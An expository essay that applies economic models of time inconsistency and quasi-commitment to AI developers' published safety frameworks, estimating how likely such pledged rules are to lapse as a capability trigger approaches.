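# Quasi-commitment and AI developers' published safety policies: judging whether a pledged rule will last

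## Why a safety rule can be worth announcing and tempting to drop

In a safety framework, an AI developer states which capabilities of its models require which safeguards, and what it will do if those safeguards are missing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve developers with such a document, under names like Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. Developers write these documents themselves and can change them.

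Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, described the general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and if necessary must delay releasing or even developing the model until it does. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development, so OpenAI cannot finish training it and add the safeguards afterwards. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines Critical as the level at which a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each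 step. A model reaching that level is the rule's trigger, the event after which OpenAI has to give something up to follow the rule.

Many people act on a framework long before any trigger is reached. Zhu notes that regulators, auditors and the public read it to learn what a developer has promised. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish one and to justify any material modification within thirty days. Staff organise their work around it. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's policy with getting many separate departments to cooperate on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), and doubts that the company would have managed this otherwise. Rivals also watch it.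 GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* predicted that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite would affect what other companies did next, and warned that some might treat it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. There is less evidence about customers, but a firm that builds its product on a model has reason to care whether the supplier might hold back the next one.

### The flood plain and the central bank

A plan that is best for its author when announced can stop being best once others have acted on it. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They argued against treating economic policy like steering a rocket, where the controller picks the best move at each moment given the current position, because people, unlike rockets, try to guess what the controller will do next and act on the guess.

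Suppose society would be better off with no houses in a certain flood plain, but that if people did live there, it would be sensible to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. The government announces that it will build no flood defences. If people believed this, nobody would settle on the plain, and keeping to the announcement would cost the government nothing. But would-be settlers can foresee that once they have built houses, the government will pay for levees rather than let an inhabited valley flood. So they build, and the government puts up the defences. It was right to announce that it would not, but once people lived on the plain, it had good reason to abandon that policy.

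The inflation example needs a little algebra. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour turns out to be cheap, firms hire, and unemployment falls:

u = uₙ + λ(πᵉ − π)

Here u is unemployment, uₙ is its natural rate (the rate when inflation matches expectations), πᵉ is expected inflation, π is actual inflation, and λ is a positive number measuring how strongly inflation surprises move unemployment. The central bank dislikes inflation but would also like unemployment below its natural rate. Kydland and Prescott worked this out with a diagram. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), a background paper for their Nobel Prize, gives a version that is easy to put into numbers, in which the harm grows with the square of the distance from each of the bank's targets. The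 illustration here uses a natural rate of 5%, a bank that would prefer 3% unemployment, λ = ½, and a loss of ½(u − 3)² + ⅛π².

The bank promises zero inflation. If everyone believes the promise and the bank keeps it, unemployment is 5% and the bank's loss is 2. But once firms and workers have signed wage contracts expecting zero inflation, the bank is tempted to break its promise, because it can then minimise its loss by setting inflation at 2%, which lowers unemployment to 4% and the loss to 1.

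But the people who sign wage contracts can make the same calculation. If they expect 2% inflation, the bank's best choice becomes 3%. If they expect 3%, it becomes 3.5%. Expectations settle at 4%, the only rate at which the bank's best choice matches what people expect. Inflation then surprises no one, so unemployment is back at 5%, and the loss is 4.

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
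|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public believes the promise and the bank keeps it | 0% | 0% | 5% | 2 |
| The public believes the promise and the bank breaks it | 0% | 2% | 4% | 1 |
| The public foresees what the bank will do | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4 |
| The public expects inflation and the bank delivers none | 4% | 0% | 7% | 8 |

With the freedom to choose, the bank ends up with the same unemployment as under a kept promise, but inflation is four points higher. Delivering zero inflation anyway would not help, because that produces the worst result in the table when the public expects 4%.

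Nobody in either story has bad motives. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal and that the policymaker understands the effects of policy. They wrote that policymakers should follow rules for reasons that have nothing to do with being "stupid or evil". The surprising part, according to Stokey (2003) in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, is that the problem appears even in a society of identical households, with no greedy despot and no conflict of interests.

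The flood-plain government's problem is that it can't influence settlers who have already built. Weak will is not the cause either, because the government wants the same thing on the last day as on the first, and it isn't short-sighted, because it weighs every future consequence of building the levees. By contrast, a smoker who resolves on Sunday to quit on Monday, then smokes on Monday, has had a change of preference. Economists had studied that kind of inconsistency since the 1950s, and the Nobel Prize paper distinguishes it from the government's.

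In the two-period version of their model, Kydland and Prescott show that the later choice matches the original plan if expectations about future policy don't affect what people do now, or if what they do now doesn't affect the goal. For example, if nobody would build on the plain whatever the government said, the government would have no reason to go back on whatever it announced.

### Between full commitment and discretion

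Economists have usually compared two extremes. Under full commitment, the author is certain to follow the announced plan, so people can expect zero inflation and the bank gets the outcome in the first row of the table. Under discretion, the author chooses afresh each period, unbound by any promise, which leads to the outcome in the third row.

Real central banks fit neither description well. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, object that the two extremes let the public only believe the bank or not. They open with a remark by the economist Bennett McCallum, who accepted that central banks are constantly tempted to do what suits the moment but denied that they must always give in.

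AI developers are in much the same position. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version of a policy that was less than three years old when this version took effect, and the company describes it as "a living document". This isn't full commitment, which would bind Anthropic forever. But it isn't discretion either, because the rules have changed what developers did while in force. In May 2025, by Karnofsky's account, Anthropic switched on a stricter set of protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Schaumburg and Tambalotti call the case in between quasi-commitment, in which the author follows a plan until it lapses, and everyone knows the probability that it will lapse in each period (the lapse rate).

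### When the delay falls due

A developer that publishes a safety rule is in a position like the bank's. After the announcement, engineers who care about safety take jobs there, customers sign contracts, legislators decide how much more regulation is needed, and rivals decide how cautious to be. Months or years later, a model reaches the rule's trigger, and the developer is supposed to delay it. By then the developer has already had much of the benefit of the rule. Delaying the model won't change those earlier decisions, just as keeping inflation low doesn't change a wage bargain that unions have already struck. One drawback of revising the rule, though, is that the developer loses trust it will need later.

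Kydland and Prescott's two exceptions apply here too. If nobody outside the company had acted on the expectation that it would keep the rule, or if the company gained nothing from such actions, dropping the rule would be an ordinary change of internal plans rather than a case of time inconsistency.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives a fair idea of how much a safety rule can burden a developer. On August 7 the company determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. New monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored,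 and security work had brought "great cost and delays" to research. Not all of this was due to the rule, since OpenAI was also responding to a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Still, the company accepted real expense and delays when ignoring its own threshold would have been easier, at least in the short run. It released Astra on September 3 with what it called significantly strengthened protections. It had also announced in the August post that it would revise the framework.

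### Three reasons for changing a rule

That last detail alone should not count against OpenAI. The company said it wanted the framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment, which sounds like an extension. Time inconsistency is only one of at least three reasons developers change their rules.

The first case is temptation. The event that triggers the rule has happened roughly as the developer foresaw, and the rule would still have been the right one to announce, but the developer would now gain by dropping it.

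A developer may instead change a rule because it has learned that the rule was badly made. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it lengthened the interval between model evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) records in its version log that it had finished one round three days late, had used the time to improve the tests, and concluded that the short interval encouraged rushed work. Karnofsky gives a larger example. He had expected models to cross a fairly visible line between safe and dangerous. But more than nine months after Anthropic had stopped being able to argue convincingly that one risk was low, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite an expensive randomised trial.

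The environment can also change while the author's understanding stays the same. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for this with an escape clause, a condition under which the author may depart from a rule without breaking it. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the risks have really shifted, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic gives a related reason for its 2026 rewrite, which ended its pledge to pause unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. Anthropic expects this situation but says it has not yet arisen.

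One way to tell temptation from other reasons for dropping a rule is to ask whether the rule's author would have included the exception at the start, had anyone thought of it. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer for general readers, points out that a rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as its author sets them in advance. A central bank could sensibly promise zero inflation except in wartime, but the promise would be worthless if it also made an exception for when unions had just signed contracts relying on it.

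The test is easier to state than to apply from outside, since one revision can have several motives. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's rewrite includes all three. He puts learning from design flaws first, but also cites the political climate and competitors who would treat a pause as an opportunity. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", he writes, because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown, and he felt an enormous pull towards finding that no model had. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but a developer under that kind of pressure can avoid a pause without changing its rule, by continuing to conclude that no model has crossed the threshold.

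*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends change logs that give the reasons for each revision, so that outsiders can judge whether a developer is learning, adapting strategically or weakening its commitments. These logs would help, but a stated reason is weak evidence on its own. A developer that had given in to the temptation to weaken a rule would be unlikely to admit it, and could easily claim to be learning or adapting strategically instead.

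As a remedy for this temptation, Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies. Congress, for instance, might pass monetary rules that took effect only after two years. A similar delay would stop a developer that was merely tempted to drop a safety rule, but it would also stop one that had just discovered the rule was wrong. This is a practical concern because these policies can change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

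## The quasi-commitment model and what it says a fragile promise is worth

*Models of Policy under Stochastic Replanning* (Roberds, 1986) describes a government somewhere between full commitment and discretion. Successive administrations set policy, and a simple random process determines when each one replaces the last. In 2003, Schaumburg and Tambalotti extended the mathematics of this model and reinterpreted the turnover rate. If administrations change often, people have little reason to rely on the current one's promises, so the average time between changes can serve as a measure of credibility.

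### How a plan ends

At the start of each quarter, everyone sees whether the current plan continues. With probability q it does, and the central banker in office does what the plan prescribes. With probability α = 1 − q, the lapse rate, a successor takes over, ignores the old promises and chooses whatever plan looks best from that day on. The successor follows the new plan until it lapses too. Because α never changes, an old plan is as likely to lapse as a new one. Plans last 1/α quarters on average, and the chance that today's plan is still in force k quarters from now is qᵏ.

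The successor has the same goals as the predecessor and may be the same person. Debortoli and Nunes note in *Loose Commitment* that the mathematics is the same whoever reconsiders the plan. In *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Macroeconomic Models*, Debortoli, Maih and Nunes suggest that a central bank's plan could end if the dominant view on its committee changes, or if politicians or the financial industry put more pressure on the bank for a time.

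Because the public allows for α, the bank cannot fool people on average. Schaumburg and Tambalotti remark that people are in a sense just as surprised when a plan continues as when it ends, since they gave some weight to both. In most theories of reputation, the threat of punishment stops policymakers from ever breaking a promise in equilibrium, whereas in this model promises fail at a steady rate. The model takes that rate as given, so, as Schaumburg and Tambalotti concede, it assumes credibility rather than explaining it. They name a lapse rate that varies with circumstances as an obvious next step.

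### The equations

The central bank in this model wants zero inflation and output at its efficient level, and in a calm economy it could have both forever. Schaumburg and Tambalotti deliberately left out the wish for extra employment that the bank has in the wage-contract example, to isolate what a bank gains from being able to make promises. The bank runs into difficulty when cost-push shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, raise inflation at any given level of output. It can then hold inflation down only by causing a recession.

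Its loss in quarter t is

Lₜ = πₜ² + w xₜ²

Here πₜ is inflation, xₜ is the output gap (the percentage by which output exceeds its efficient level, so it is negative in a recession), and w is the weight the bank puts on output. The bank minimises the expected sum of these losses over all future quarters, multiplying each loss by β, a number just below 1, for each quarter it lies in the future.

Inflation follows a Phillips curve with two expectation terms:

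πₜ = κxₜ + βq Eₜ[πₜ₊₁ if the plan is kept] + β(1 − q) Eₜ[πₜ₊₁ if it lapses] + uₜ

The number κ measures how strongly output moves prices, Eₜ[…] is what people expect in quarter t, and uₜ is the cost-push shock. Here u no longer stands for unemployment, and the λ below is unrelated to the λ in the earlier unemployment equation. Expected inflation matters because firms change their prices only occasionally, so they set today's price with future costs in mind.

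The bank controls the first expectation because it writes the plan, but the second depends on what a successor will do, which the current bank's promises cannot change. As q falls, the first term gets less weight and the second gets more, so the bank's announcements have less effect on current prices.

At the start of a plan, the bank therefore minimises

E₀ Σ (βq)ᵏ [Lₖ + β(1 − q)V(uₖ₊₁)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

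where V(uₖ₊₁) is the expected loss from the quarter in which a successor takes over. The product βq is the effective discount factor. It looks like impatience, but the bank cares about the distant future as much as ever. It multiplies by q because its own plan governs quarter k only with probability qᵏ, and the losses under later plans enter through V.

If q = 1, the successor drops out of both formulas and the bank has full commitment. If q = 0, a plan covers only one quarter, so the bank cannot influence expectations and acts under discretion.

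### One shock, worked through

The following illustration uses β = 0.99, κ = 0.1275 and ε = 6, where ε measures how readily customers switch between competing products. *Imperfect Credibility versus No Credibility of Optimal Monetary Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) uses the same textbook values. If the bank's loss reflects the welfare of households, the weight on output is w = κ/ε, or about 0.021. The results below on the gain from commitment then depend only on β and the product κε, which is 0.765.

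Suppose shocks are uncorrelated, so this quarter's shock doesn't help predict the next. People then can't foresee which way a successor will need to push inflation, so they expect zero on average and the second expectation term vanishes. Now suppose a shock of one percentage point hits the economy in the first quarter, with none afterwards.

Under discretion, the bank takes expectations as given and accepts some inflation and some lost output. The best combination is x = −επ, which gives inflation of 1/(1 + κε), or 0.57%, and output 3.4% below its efficient level. Both return to normal a quarter later.

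A bank with full commitment can do better by promising to keep the recession going after the shock has passed. Firms that expect prices to fall next quarter raise them less now, so the bank can get lower inflation with a milder recession in the first quarter.

| Quarter | Discretion: inflation | Discretion: output gap | Discretion: loss | Full commitment: inflation | Full commitment: output gap | Full commitment: discounted loss |
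|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57% | −3.4% | 0.567 | 0.43% | −2.6% | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.24% | −1.1% | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11% | −0.5% | 0.016 |
| Later | 0 | 0 | 0 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.003 |
| Total | | | 0.567 | | | 0.429 |

In the second quarter, the bank is tempted to drop the plan. The shock is over, firms have already set their first-quarter prices, and the bank could have zero inflation and normal output at once. Keeping to the plan instead means a recession and falling prices, with a remaining loss of about 0.105 that the bank would avoid by dropping the plan.

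For values of q in between, the bank's best plan spreads the recession out in the same way, only less effectively. While the plan lasts, the output gap shrinks by a constant factor λ each quarter. To find λ, combine the bank's best choice with the Phillips curve and take the smaller root of

βqλ² − (1 + βq + κε)λ + 1 = 0

The larger root would make the recession grow without limit. First-quarter inflation is λ times the shock. The losses from one shock, each weighted by β and by the chance that the plan is still running, sum to λ times the square of the shock. A new shock arrives every quarter, so the total expected loss is proportional to λ. The totals in the table are in line with this, since λ is 0.567 for q = 0 and 0.429 for q = 1.

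The share of the gain from full commitment that a less reliable plan captures is then easy to compute:

| Average life of a plan (1/α) | Chance of surviving a quarter (q) | λ | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter (discretion) | 0 | 0.567 | 0% |
| 2 quarters | 0.50 | 0.496 | 51% |
| 4 quarters | 0.75 | 0.462 | 76% |
| 10 quarters | 0.90 | 0.442 | 91% |
| 20 quarters | 0.95 | 0.436 | 95% |
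| For ever (full commitment) | 1 | 0.429 | 100% |

### Cheap in years, dear in probability

Schaumburg and Tambalotti's main finding is that most of the gain from commitment comes at fairly low levels of credibility. With their values for the economy, plans that last six quarters on average deliver 75% of the gain, and plans that last 14 quarters on average deliver 90%. (The formula above gives 79% and 91% for those values.) Even plans that last two quarters on average cut inflation volatility by more than half, with no visible effect on output volatility.

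As the table shows, this encouraging result for fragile promises depends heavily on how credibility is measured. The gain rises almost linearly with q, the chance that a plan survives each quarter. A plan with a 50% chance gets about 50% of the gain, and one with a 90% chance gets about 90%. The steep early rise appears only when credibility is measured by a plan's average life. Since q = 1 − 1/(average life), going from one quarter to two raises q by 0.5, while going from ten quarters to twenty raises it by just 0.05. Even a plan that lasts only six quarters on average has a five-in-six chance of surviving any given quarter.

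As in the wage-contract example, a bank has to cause a deeper recession to keep a promise that people doubted. With q = ½, the plan prescribes an output gap of −1.5% in the second quarter, against −1.1% under full commitment, because the doubters expected the plan to lapse and did not hold their prices down as much. Schaumburg and Tambalotti offer this as a crude description of the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker, who took over a bank with little credibility as an inflation fighter and pushed through a painful disinflation anyway. In their model, though, keeping the promise does not make the bank more credible, because the public never revises its estimate of α. Similarly, a developer whose safety rule few people believe could bear the full loss from delaying a model after having benefited less from the rule beforehand.

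### Promises that take longer to pay off

Another of Schaumburg and Tambalotti's results shows that the straight line does not always hold. When they gave output as much weight as inflation in the bank's objective (w = 1), plans needed an average life of two years to capture half the gain and nearly five years to capture 75%. In the formula, this change lowers κε to 0.01, and a plan with q = 0.75 captures 30% of the gain, down from 76% in the illustration.

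This is because a bank that strongly dislikes recessions prefers a long, shallow one. In the first illustration, the output gap more than halves each quarter, so a plan has most of its effect within a year. With w = 1, under full commitment, the gap takes about seven quarters to halve. Most of what the bank promises is then far in the future, and a plan that usually lapses within a year or so seldom lasts long enough to deliver it.

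Debortoli and Nunes found something similar in an economy with taxes. Their government pays for public services by taxing wages and capital, and must balance its budget every year. It wants investors to expect low taxes on capital so that they build more of it. Once the capital exists, the government is tempted to tax it, because owners can't easily withdraw it and can only use it less intensively. The long-run tax rate on capital is zero with full commitment and about 19% under discretion.

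Debortoli and Nunes then lowered the yearly chance of keeping the plan from 1 to 0.75, which gives governments' plans an average life of four years:

| | Full commitment | q = 0.75 | q = 0.50 | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | 0% | 13.1% | 16.3% | 18.7% |
| Tax on wages | 38.4% | 25.1% | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Capital stock | 1.122 | 0.947 | 0.899 | 0.870 |

The economy moves about 69% of the way towards discretion, compared with the 25% it would move if the effect were linear. Welfare follows much the same pattern. Moving from discretion to full commitment is worth as much to households as 3.65% more private consumption, but raising q from 0 to 0.25 delivers only 13% of that gain, and most of the gain comes when q is already high.

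When Debortoli and Nunes compare the two models, they say that Schaumburg and Tambalotti's central bank gets about 90% of the gain from commitment at q = 0.75. That figure fits a four-year plan, which is what 0.75 means if a period is a year. But Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model is quarterly, so 0.75 means a one-year plan, and the gain must be below the 75% they report for a six-quarter plan. The contrast between the models still holds on either reading. A four-year plan gives the central bank nearly all of the gain but leaves the tax economy closer to discretion than to full commitment.

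To find the cause of the difference, Debortoli and Nunes switched the monetary model to yearly periods, which did not change the overall result. They also let past inflation affect current inflation, so that the central bank, like the government in their fiscal model, could influence the economy its successor inherits. This moved the results slightly in the expected direction. They concluded that monetary and fiscal policy may simply differ in this respect.

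Slow payoffs seem to explain much of the difference. Capital in the tax economy wears out at about 8% a year, so an investor deciding whether to build has to consider taxes well beyond the next four years. The best plan for each new government is also slow, starting with high taxes on capital and lowering them only as the government's commitment builds up. Because a new government restarts the plan every four years on average, the economy spends much of its time in the early, high-tax part. The central bank in the first illustration, by contrast, needs people to believe it for only two or three quarters.

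Safety frameworks are closer to the tax case. A rule about a dangerous capability may place no real burden on the developer until a model reaches the trigger, perhaps two years after publication. With q = 0.75 per quarter, the rule has a 10% chance of still being in force by then (0.75⁸), though a monetary plan with the same lapse rate captured 76% of the gain. With q = 0.9, the chance is 43%. An engineer or legislator who relies on the rule should therefore compare its average life with the time until the trigger. A rule with an average life of ten quarters is likely to hold next quarter but much less likely to hold in 2030.

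Debortoli and Nunes also tried to estimate realistic values of q for governments. American political history suggests about 0.8 a year if a plan lasts as long as the government that made it, and Italian history suggests a value near 0. They cite a study of election manifestos that found 63% of pledges were carried out in Britain and 71% in Canada. They suspect these figures are too high, because many of the pledges were ones the winning party had no temptation to break. Counting how many of an AI developer's commitments have survived may overstate the developer's reliability for the same reason.

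### A debt that disappears

A second model seems to show that even a very reliable promise can be worth nothing. Debortoli and Nunes (2011), in *Lack of Commitment and the Level of Debt*, studied a government that finances public services with a wage tax and one-year bonds. The government always repays its debts but may go back on its plan for taxes and spending.

The government is tempted to depart from its earlier plan because a tax cut now can raise the price of its bonds. If it has old debt to repay and cuts taxes while selling new bonds to repay it, households have more to spend this year than next. They want to save, so they pay more for the bonds, and the government borrows more cheaply. If the government had planned the tax cut a year earlier, it would have faced an offsetting cost, because households would have expected the cut, saved less in the meantime and paid less for last year's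 bonds. A government that makes a new plan now can ignore this cost because it has already sold those bonds.

With full commitment, a country's long-run debt depends on its starting debt, so a heavily indebted country stays heavily indebted. With no commitment, each government pays debt down because it knows that its successor will be tempted to manipulate bond prices as long as there is debt to refinance, and that bond buyers know this too. In the main calibration, debt starts at about half of GDP and falls towards zero, where the temptation disappears.

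Debortoli and Nunes then gave the government a plan that it keeps with probability q. For any q below 1, however close, debt has the same possible resting points as it does with no commitment. With q = 0.9, average debt falls towards zero much as it does with q = 0.5. When public spending is small relative to private spending and responds little to debt, debt instead settles at a positive level, though never above 20% of GDP in the cases they tried.

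A very small probability of a lapse can have a large effect because full commitment does not push debt up or down. In the simplest version of the model, a fully committed government is indifferent between many levels of debt because they all give households the same lifetime welfare. Even the slightest chance of a lapse makes the government prefer zero debt and move there at once. In the general version, the governing equation multiplies the terms that push debt down by the probability of a lapse. A tiny chance of a lapse therefore probably matters much more for debt in the long run than for debt in ten years.

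The debt result also concerns the level of debt, whereas Schaumburg and Tambalotti measured how much better off a promise leaves people. Debt can change completely while welfare hardly moves. The model is good evidence that an almost certain promise can lead to different long-run behaviour from a certain one, but poor evidence that an almost certain promise is worthless.

### Is almost no credibility different from none?

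Chatelain and Ralf raise the opposite possibility, that a promise very unlikely to be kept is still worth a great deal. In their view, Schaumburg and Tambalotti were right that the model approaches full commitment as q approaches 1, but wrong that it approaches discretion as q approaches 0. They argue that a bank with any chance of keeping its word, even one in ten million, differs in kind from a bank with no chance, because the first takes expectations into account and the second ignores them.

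They use the same β, κ and ε as the illustration above, but with persistent shocks, so that 80% of each shock carries over to the next quarter (ρ = 0.8). A one-point shock initially raises inflation by 0.57 points at q = 0.0000001 and by 1.03 points at q = 0. The welfare loss jumps from 0.03% above the full-commitment level to 89% above it. If this were right, a safety framework that almost nobody expected to last would be nearly as good as a binding one.

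The worked example has no such jump. As q falls to zero, λ rises smoothly to 1/(1 + κε) = 0.567, which is exactly the loss under discretion. Chatelain and Ralf's own figures also give reason for caution, because in them a bank that keeps its plan once in ten million times does better than one that keeps it four times out of five. The second bank's loss is 3.2% above the full-commitment level.

The jump comes from how they handle the successor. Their Phillips curve correctly includes the inflation that people expect if the plan lapses, and they write this term down in their appendix, but it drops out when they solve the equations. This does no harm if shocks are uncorrelated, because the term is then zero. If shocks are persistent, the term is not zero, because people expect part of today's shock to last into next quarter and a successor to let some of it through into inflation. When q is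 near zero, a successor is almost certain to be in charge, so dropping the term removes nearly all of expected inflation.

It is not hard to put the term back. Let h be first-quarter inflation per unit of shock under any new plan. If the plan lapses next quarter, people expect inflation of hρuₜ, which works like an addition to the current shock. Solving for the h that is consistent with itself gives

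h = λ/(1 − βρλ)

This rises smoothly from 0.65 under full commitment to 1.03, the discretion value, as q approaches zero. The total loss, including losses after lapses, is proportional to λ/(1 − βρλ)², which is also smooth.

| q | Loss above full commitment, Chatelain and Ralf | Loss above full commitment, with the successor's inflation restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 37% |
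| 0.1 | 10.9% | 78% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.03% | 89% |
| 0 | 89% | 89% |

Debortoli and colleagues keep the term in their general method. They guess what a successor would do, work out the current bank's best plan, check whether a successor would act as guessed, and repeat until the guess matches the successor's behavior. Discretion is the limiting case of their formulation at q = 0.

Chatelain and Ralf also point out that in Schaumburg and Tambalotti's published results, inflation first jumps by 4.9 under discretion and by only 2.5 at the lowest credibility shown. But in the 2003 version of those charts, the least credible bank's plans last two quarters on average, which makes q one half, so a large gap between that bank and discretion is expected.

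They also show that the bank's rule changes sign. When the rule is written as a response to inflation and the current shock, output rises with inflation if the bank is slightly credible, but falls under discretion. This difference in the formulas has little effect on what the bank does. By their own equations, output and inflation in the first quarter of any plan are related as they are under discretion, x = −επ, and when q is close to zero, almost every quarter is the first quarter of a plan.

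Their doubts about discretion itself are harder to dismiss. The standard solution assumes that inflation tracks the shock exactly, which requires the bank and the public to know the economy perfectly. In their simulations, a 10% error in initial inflation grows to 110% within four quarters under discretion, but shrinks below 1% within eight quarters when the bank has even very little credibility. They add in *Policy Maker's Credibility with Predetermined Instruments for Forward-Looking Targets* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) that the public would not believe in a policy that destabilises inflation in this way. The standard solution avoids the problem by assuming that expectations respond only to the shock and that people rule out runaway inflation. A reader who finds those assumptions implausible has reason to doubt percentages like the 76% for a one-year plan, because they all measure the gain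 over a form of discretion that may never have existed in a real economy.

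## What decides whether a rule survives a chance to revise it

The quasi-commitment model takes the lapse rate as given. Debortoli, Maih and Nunes call this a simplification, much like the common assumption that firms change their prices at random dates, and warn that letting the rule's author choose when to revise it could make larger models too complex to handle. Anyone judging a developer's safety rule also has to consider, above all, how likely the rule is to lapse in the quarter when it becomes hard to follow. A run of quarters in which the rule was easy to follow is a poor guide to that.

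### Temptation against cost

Suppose the author of a rule has one revision opportunity each quarter. Let G be the temptation, meaning what the author would gain by changing the rule at that moment, and let C be the cost of revising it. The rule survives if G is no larger than C. Outsiders don't know in advance how large G will be, so for them the lapse rate is a probability:

α = P(G > C)

To put numbers on this, assume that G follows an exponential distribution with mean g, so that small temptations are common and large ones rare. Then

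α = exp(−C/g)

Only the ratio of C to g matters, so any unit will do, as long as both use the same one.

| Mean temptation (g) | Cost of revising (C) | Lapse rate per quarter | Average life at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5% | 20 quarters |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 2.7 quarters |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 quarters |
| 3 | 3 | 37% | 2.7 quarters |

If C stays fixed and each quarter's temptation is a fresh draw from the same distribution, α is constant, as in the basic model. Schaumburg and Tambalotti mention this reading, in which α is the probability of an extreme shock and shocks in different quarters are independent. They add that other ways of tying the lapse rate to the state of the economy are generally much harder to work with.

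Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, apply a similar test to governments that fix their exchange rate to stop inflation. A devaluation that nobody expected improves the trade balance, and the value of that improvement, x per point of devaluation, jumps when the country runs short of foreign currency. But devaluation also brings inflation, and the harm from a devaluation of π points is ½hπ², where h measures how much the government dislikes inflation. The best devaluation is therefore x/h, and it leaves the government better off by x²/2h than if it had kept the peg. That is G. If breaking the promise costs C, the government devalues only when

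x > √(2hC)

The largest shock a peg can withstand grows only with the square root of the penalty for breaking it, which makes a promise hard to strengthen. To withstand a shock twice as severe, a peg needs a penalty four times as large.

Cukierman and colleagues also allow for a government that faces no penalty for breaking its word. It makes the same announcement as a dependable government because it loses nothing by doing so. The public therefore can't infer C, the penalty for breaking a promise, from how firmly a government speaks.

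### As the trigger approaches

The last row of the table matters most for safety rules. C is still 3, but the mean temptation has risen from 1 to 3 and the lapse rate from 5% to 37%. Something like this should happen to any rule that requires little of a developer until a model nears the trigger and a great deal afterwards.

Suppose the mean temptation stays at 1 for a year, while no model is close, and then climbs by half a point each quarter:

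| Quarter | Mean temptation | Lapse rate | Chance that the rule is still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 5% | 82% after the fourth quarter |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14% | 70% |
| 6 | 2 | 22% | 55% |
| 7 | 2.5 | 30% | 38% |
| 8 | 3 | 37% | 24% |

An observer who measured the lapse rate in the first year and assumed it would continue would give the rule a 66% chance of lasting two years, but the true figure is 24%. Using the average rate over all eight quarters is not much better. That average, 15%, is three times the first-year rate but less than half the rate in the last quarter, so it too understates lapses once the rule starts to bind.

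Central banks face the same pattern. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) list the times when surprise inflation is most useful to a government: recessions, wars, periods of high underlying unemployment, and periods of heavy government debt that inflation would erode. They also expect governments at war to care less about the future, so the prospect of losing their reputation deters them less when the temptation to inflate is greatest.

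Doubt that a promise will last can add to the temptation to break it. Chile fixed its currency at 39 pesos to the dollar in June 1979 and presented this as a lasting commitment. By 1981, Cukierman and colleagues report, the current-account deficit had reached about 17% of GDP and real interest rates 58%, mainly because businesses and savers already expected a devaluation. Each month of keeping the promise did more economic damage because people had stopped believing it. The government held on until June 1982, when copper prices had fallen sharply and foreign lenders had pulled back. Output fell by 14% that year, which Cukierman and colleagues blame on domestic policy at least as much as on the outside shocks. A high C had kept the peg in place well past the point where abandoning it would have done less damage.

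A change of leadership is better treated as a revision opportunity, at which the new person also has to weigh G against C. In the basic model, a successor drops the old plan on arrival, but this did not happen in Argentina. Labour unrest forced out Adalbert Krieger Vasena, the minister behind the country's 1967 stabilisation plan, in 1969. The next minister at first kept the exchange rate where it was and devalued only in June 1970.

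### Rules that survive although changing them is cheap

Many documents last for years even though their authors could change them in an afternoon. In the first table, however, a rule with C = 0.1 lapses in nine quarters out of ten, because the formula uses an exponential distribution, which always gives the author some temptation. Often an author has none and leaves the rule alone because, on review, it still seems the best one available.

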